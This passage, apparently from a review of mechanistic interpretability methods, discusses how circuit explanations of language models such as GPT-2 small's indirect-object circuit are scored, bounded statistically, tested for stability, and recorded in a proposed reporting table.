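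The worse of two explanations can also get the better score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits from four automated search methods. In 13.2 to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the lower KL divergence on one set of prompts was worse at reproducing the model's answers on another set.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, since KL divergence covers the whole distribution and an answer depends only on the top choice. The amount of disagreement also depends on the ablation method. In a separate test on edited versions of a published circuit for predicting later years, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence in 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. In those zero-ablation pairs, the worse circuit was behind by 25.5 percentage points on average. Geng and colleagues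 also measured the answers under resampling, which probably biases this comparison towards resampling.

### A record of what is missing

No published standard includes all the entries in the table below. The record combines measures that different researchers have used separately.

| Entry | Mistake it helps to catch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, input distribution and score, with raw values and baseline | Treating a result on one template as a result on ordinary text | None |
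| Number of active units or connections | Praising an explanation that simplifies nothing | None |
| What was discarded at each layer, and what replaced it | Comparing scores from different ablations | None |
| Local error at each layer | Missing two bad replacements that cancel | One run of the original model per prompt |
| Sensitivity at each layer | Ignoring a small error that does a lot of damage | One run per layer per prompt |
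| Teacher-forced and online damage | Trusting replacements that work only on clean inputs | Two more runs per prompt |
| Interaction term | Adding up separate damages that don't add | None beyond the rows above |
| What was frozen | Reading a perfect match as a complete explanation | None to state; new runs to test |
| Worst prompts found, and how hard anyone searched | Overlooking failures that an average hides | Open-ended |
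| Results on new samples, other settings and randomised networks | Mistaking a product of the method for a fact about the model | Often 100 or more repeat searches |
| Confidence limit from held-out prompts | Reading too much into a small sample | Thousands of runs |
| Verified limit, with its input set | Missing failures that no search has found | Minutes to hours for small networks; out of reach for whole language models |

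For each prompt, a researcher runs the original model once, then once per layer with only that layer replaced, and then twice with all the layers replaced, once online and once teacher-forced. That makes 15 runs for a 12-layer model and 39 for a 36-layer one. The ACDC search tests up to 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small, with a run for each, so these entries add little computation to finding a circuit that way.

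The single-layer runs also give each layer's sensitivity, which is the change in the output divided by the size of the local error. This ratio describes only the errors that occurred, and the largest possible ratio may be much higher.

Finding the worst prompts takes a search, by people or by another program, and "no failures found" means little without the number of attempts. Prompts found this way also have to stay out of the average, or it will no longer describe the stated inputs. Asiaee gives a way to use one set of tests both to find failures and to estimate the average. If the search makes a test four times as likely as it would be under random sampling, its result counts a quarter as much. In a trial on a small image classifier, though, targeted tests were no faster. Showing that an explanation agreed with the network less than 70% of the time took a median of 118 targeted tests,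 compared with 88 random ones.

### A limit without an explanation of the remainder

Held-out prompts give a limit on the average error even if nobody understands the discarded part. The researcher finishes the explanation, draws $n$ new prompts independently from the stated distribution, and gives each an error score between 0 and 1. If the average score is $\hat{\mu}$, then with 95% confidence the true average is at most

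$$\hat{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

This is Hoeffding's limit, the one-sided form of the margin given earlier for causal scrubbing scores. It adds 0.039 to the measured rate at 1,000 prompts and 0.012 at 10,000, regardless of model size. If the explained model's answer differs from the original's on 5% of 1,000 prompts, the true rate of disagreement is at most 8.9%.

The limit is tighter when no failures occur. If the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials is about 5%, so 3,000 trials without a failure put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. Putting it below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

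Hoeffding's limit ignores how much the scores vary. Asiaee uses a method that accounts for this variation by betting against each possible average. To test whether the average could be 0.90, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below 0.90. If 0.90 is the true average, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the method rules out 0.90 if the gambler reaches 20.

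A betting-based test needed 102 prompts to show that the mean recovered fraction exceeds 0.90 for a 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit. A Hoeffding bound, adjusted for repeated checking, needed 1,875 prompts. However, Asiaee caps scores at 1, so a circuit that boosts the correct name too much still gets a perfect score.

The limit fails if the researcher used the test prompts to build the explanation. In the extreme case, an explanation that just listed the model's answers to 1,000 test prompts would score perfectly on those prompts and might be useless on any others. Choosing among finished explanations causes a milder version of the problem, because the best one may have scored well by chance. If a researcher tests 100 circuits on the same 1,000 prompts and reports the best, the added term has to grow from 0.039 to 0.062. Checking the results after every prompt also widens the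 two-sided margin, from 0.043 to 0.095 at 1,000 prompts with Asiaee's simplest correction.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the prompts came from. Suppose the failure rate there is below 0.1%, but 5% of inputs in real use are of a kind that never appeared in the sample. All of those could fail, so the failure rate in use could be about 5.1%. It could be higher still if someone looking for failures chooses such inputs every time.

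Changing the interventions can matter as much as changing the inputs. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, swapping activations between images in both networks. The two networks agreed on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

### Is the circuit better than chance?

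Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** after someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's score should be unrelated to the full model's.
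- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

They tried these three tests on six circuits. Two came from networks compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests. A circuit for induction in a small model passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The indirect-object circuit and a circuit for predicting later years, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Removing about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, or 50% from the later-years circuit, had little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

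A circuit can fail the equivalence test even when the gap is small, for example if it always scores 0.01 logits below the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weak evidence if the sample is small, because both tests treat the circuit as good unless the data show otherwise. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass these tests.

Two less strict tests compare the circuit with random ones. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they are far from arbitrary even though they fail the strict tests.

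*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing an interpretability method by running it on networks with random weights to see whether it produces equally good explanations. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. For example, if 99 random networks all score lower, the p-value is 0.01. A low p-value is evidence that the method would not have found an equally good explanation in noise, but it doesn't show how much of the real network the explanation leaves out.

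### Would someone else find the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit searches on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. They drew prompts at random from the original set, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.561, measured as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

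This is partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was often about half the mean, and the standard deviation of a common gradient-based estimate often exceeded its mean. Méloux and colleagues recommend routinely reporting the overlap and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Anani and colleagues' certificate gives a stronger guarantee of stability under small changes to the dataset.

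Differences in settings can undermine an explanation more than differences in data. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched GPT-2 small for circuits for the indirect-object task, using thousands of combinations of published settings, such as the ablation method and the score. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Each statement gave the most important part of the model and the approximate number of components involved.

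Two different combinations of settings led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of combinations, was that the behaviour is in the early layers. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size, but 27.1% of pairs still disagreed when the circuits were the same size and the statements left size out.

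Mahale proposes that such a statement should be filed only if at least 80% of reasonable settings produce it. The study covers one small model and one task, and more than half of the settings yielded no circuit. Its results still show why a record should list the settings, and preferably the outcome under several of them.

### What researchers report now

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open-source program for making attribution graphs, includes error nodes in every graph. By default it uses the same pruning thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues and keeps at most 7,500 feature nodes. Users can set features to new values and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, which offers the program on its website, adds completeness and replacement scores. These tools cover several entries of the record for one prompt, but the graphs don't measure online damage, and their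 attention patterns stay frozen.

Most recent proposals for reporting standards focus more on what an explanation claims than on what it leaves out. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state whether a claim is causal, how the evidence supports it, which assumptions it needs, how at least one of those assumptions held up under testing, and what would change if they were false. None of the ten papers they read had a section on such assumptions. They report the same for another 30, but the coders saw only those papers' titles, abstracts and publication details, so the second count is little evidence about the full papers.

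Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that each study should define the quantity it estimates, the interventions it covers, and the explanations that its evidence can't distinguish. Asiaee's checklist deals more directly with what to report. It includes the distributions of inputs and interventions, the score, a confidence interval, any targeted sampling, and a correction for choosing among many components.

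In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failures and criticisms, and gradually turn them into guidelines. They follow the example of biology, where the MIAME standard lists the minimum that a gene-expression study must report. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still wrote that the field needs standard evaluation protocols and reporting practices.

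### One record, filled in

The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small is among the most studied explanations of a language model's behaviour. The record below combines figures from several studies, with a dash where they report none. The confidence limit is calculated from Geng and colleagues' result using Hoeffding's formula.

| Entry | Published figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and inputs | Choosing between two names in sentences built from templates | Wang and colleagues |
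| Size | 26 heads at particular token positions | Wang and colleagues |
| | 963 connections in a later version | Geng and colleagues |
| Discarded | All other heads; the MLPs stay in place, unexplained | Wang and colleagues |
| Replacement | Averages over sentences | Wang and colleagues |
| | Activations from other prompts | Geng and colleagues |
| Local error at each layer | — | |
| Sensitivity at each layer | — | |
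| Teacher-forced damage | — | |
| Online damage | Average preference for the right name falls from 3.56 to 3.10 logits | Wang and colleagues |
| | Same answer as the model in 99.00% of held-out tests | Geng and colleagues |
| Interaction term | — | |
| Frozen | Other heads, during the search by path patching | Wang and colleagues |
| Worst prompts found | — | |
| Worst set of removed heads found | Circuit and model differ by 3.09 logits | Wang and colleagues |
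| Strict statistical tests | Fails all three | Shi and colleagues |
| Confidence limit | Agreement of at least 86.8%, from 100 prompts | Calculated |
| Verified limit | — | |

The circuit predicts the model's answer well on ordinary sentences of this kind, but it poorly predicts what happens after certain heads fail. The confidence limit is so far below 99% only because of the sample size. The same agreement rate on 10,000 prompts would raise it to 97.8%.

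GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, so a lack of compute can't explain most of the dashes. The verified limit is an exception, because Hadad and colleagues have proved such limits only for small image classifiers. The rows also don't all describe the same version of the circuit, since later researchers had to translate a list of heads into a list of connections. Anyone relying on the circuit would need to choose one version and measure everything on it.

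### Is an incomplete explanation useful without a record?

A partial explanation is often sufficient. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. By that definition, someone fixing a bug needs only a partial explanation and can confirm the fix by testing the model. Lindsey and colleagues argue that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions, and that researchers should spend more time using them.

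For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the attribution graph for Gemma 2 2B shows features for Texas becoming active, followed by features that promote "Austin". It also shows shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. If suppressing the Texas features changes the answer, the model was using them, however many error nodes the graph contains. The unexplained computation matters much more for the claim that Texas is the only route, since another route could run through the error nodes.

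A full record for every exploratory graph would waste effort. It could also create false confidence, as Lan and colleagues warn about checklists in general. Researchers could learn to optimise the entries, and an explanation with a complete record can still have the wrong labels. A claim that one mechanism contributes to an answer may need only the inputs, the intervention and the size of the effect. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the main evidence is the online damage, the frozen parts and the search for bad prompts.
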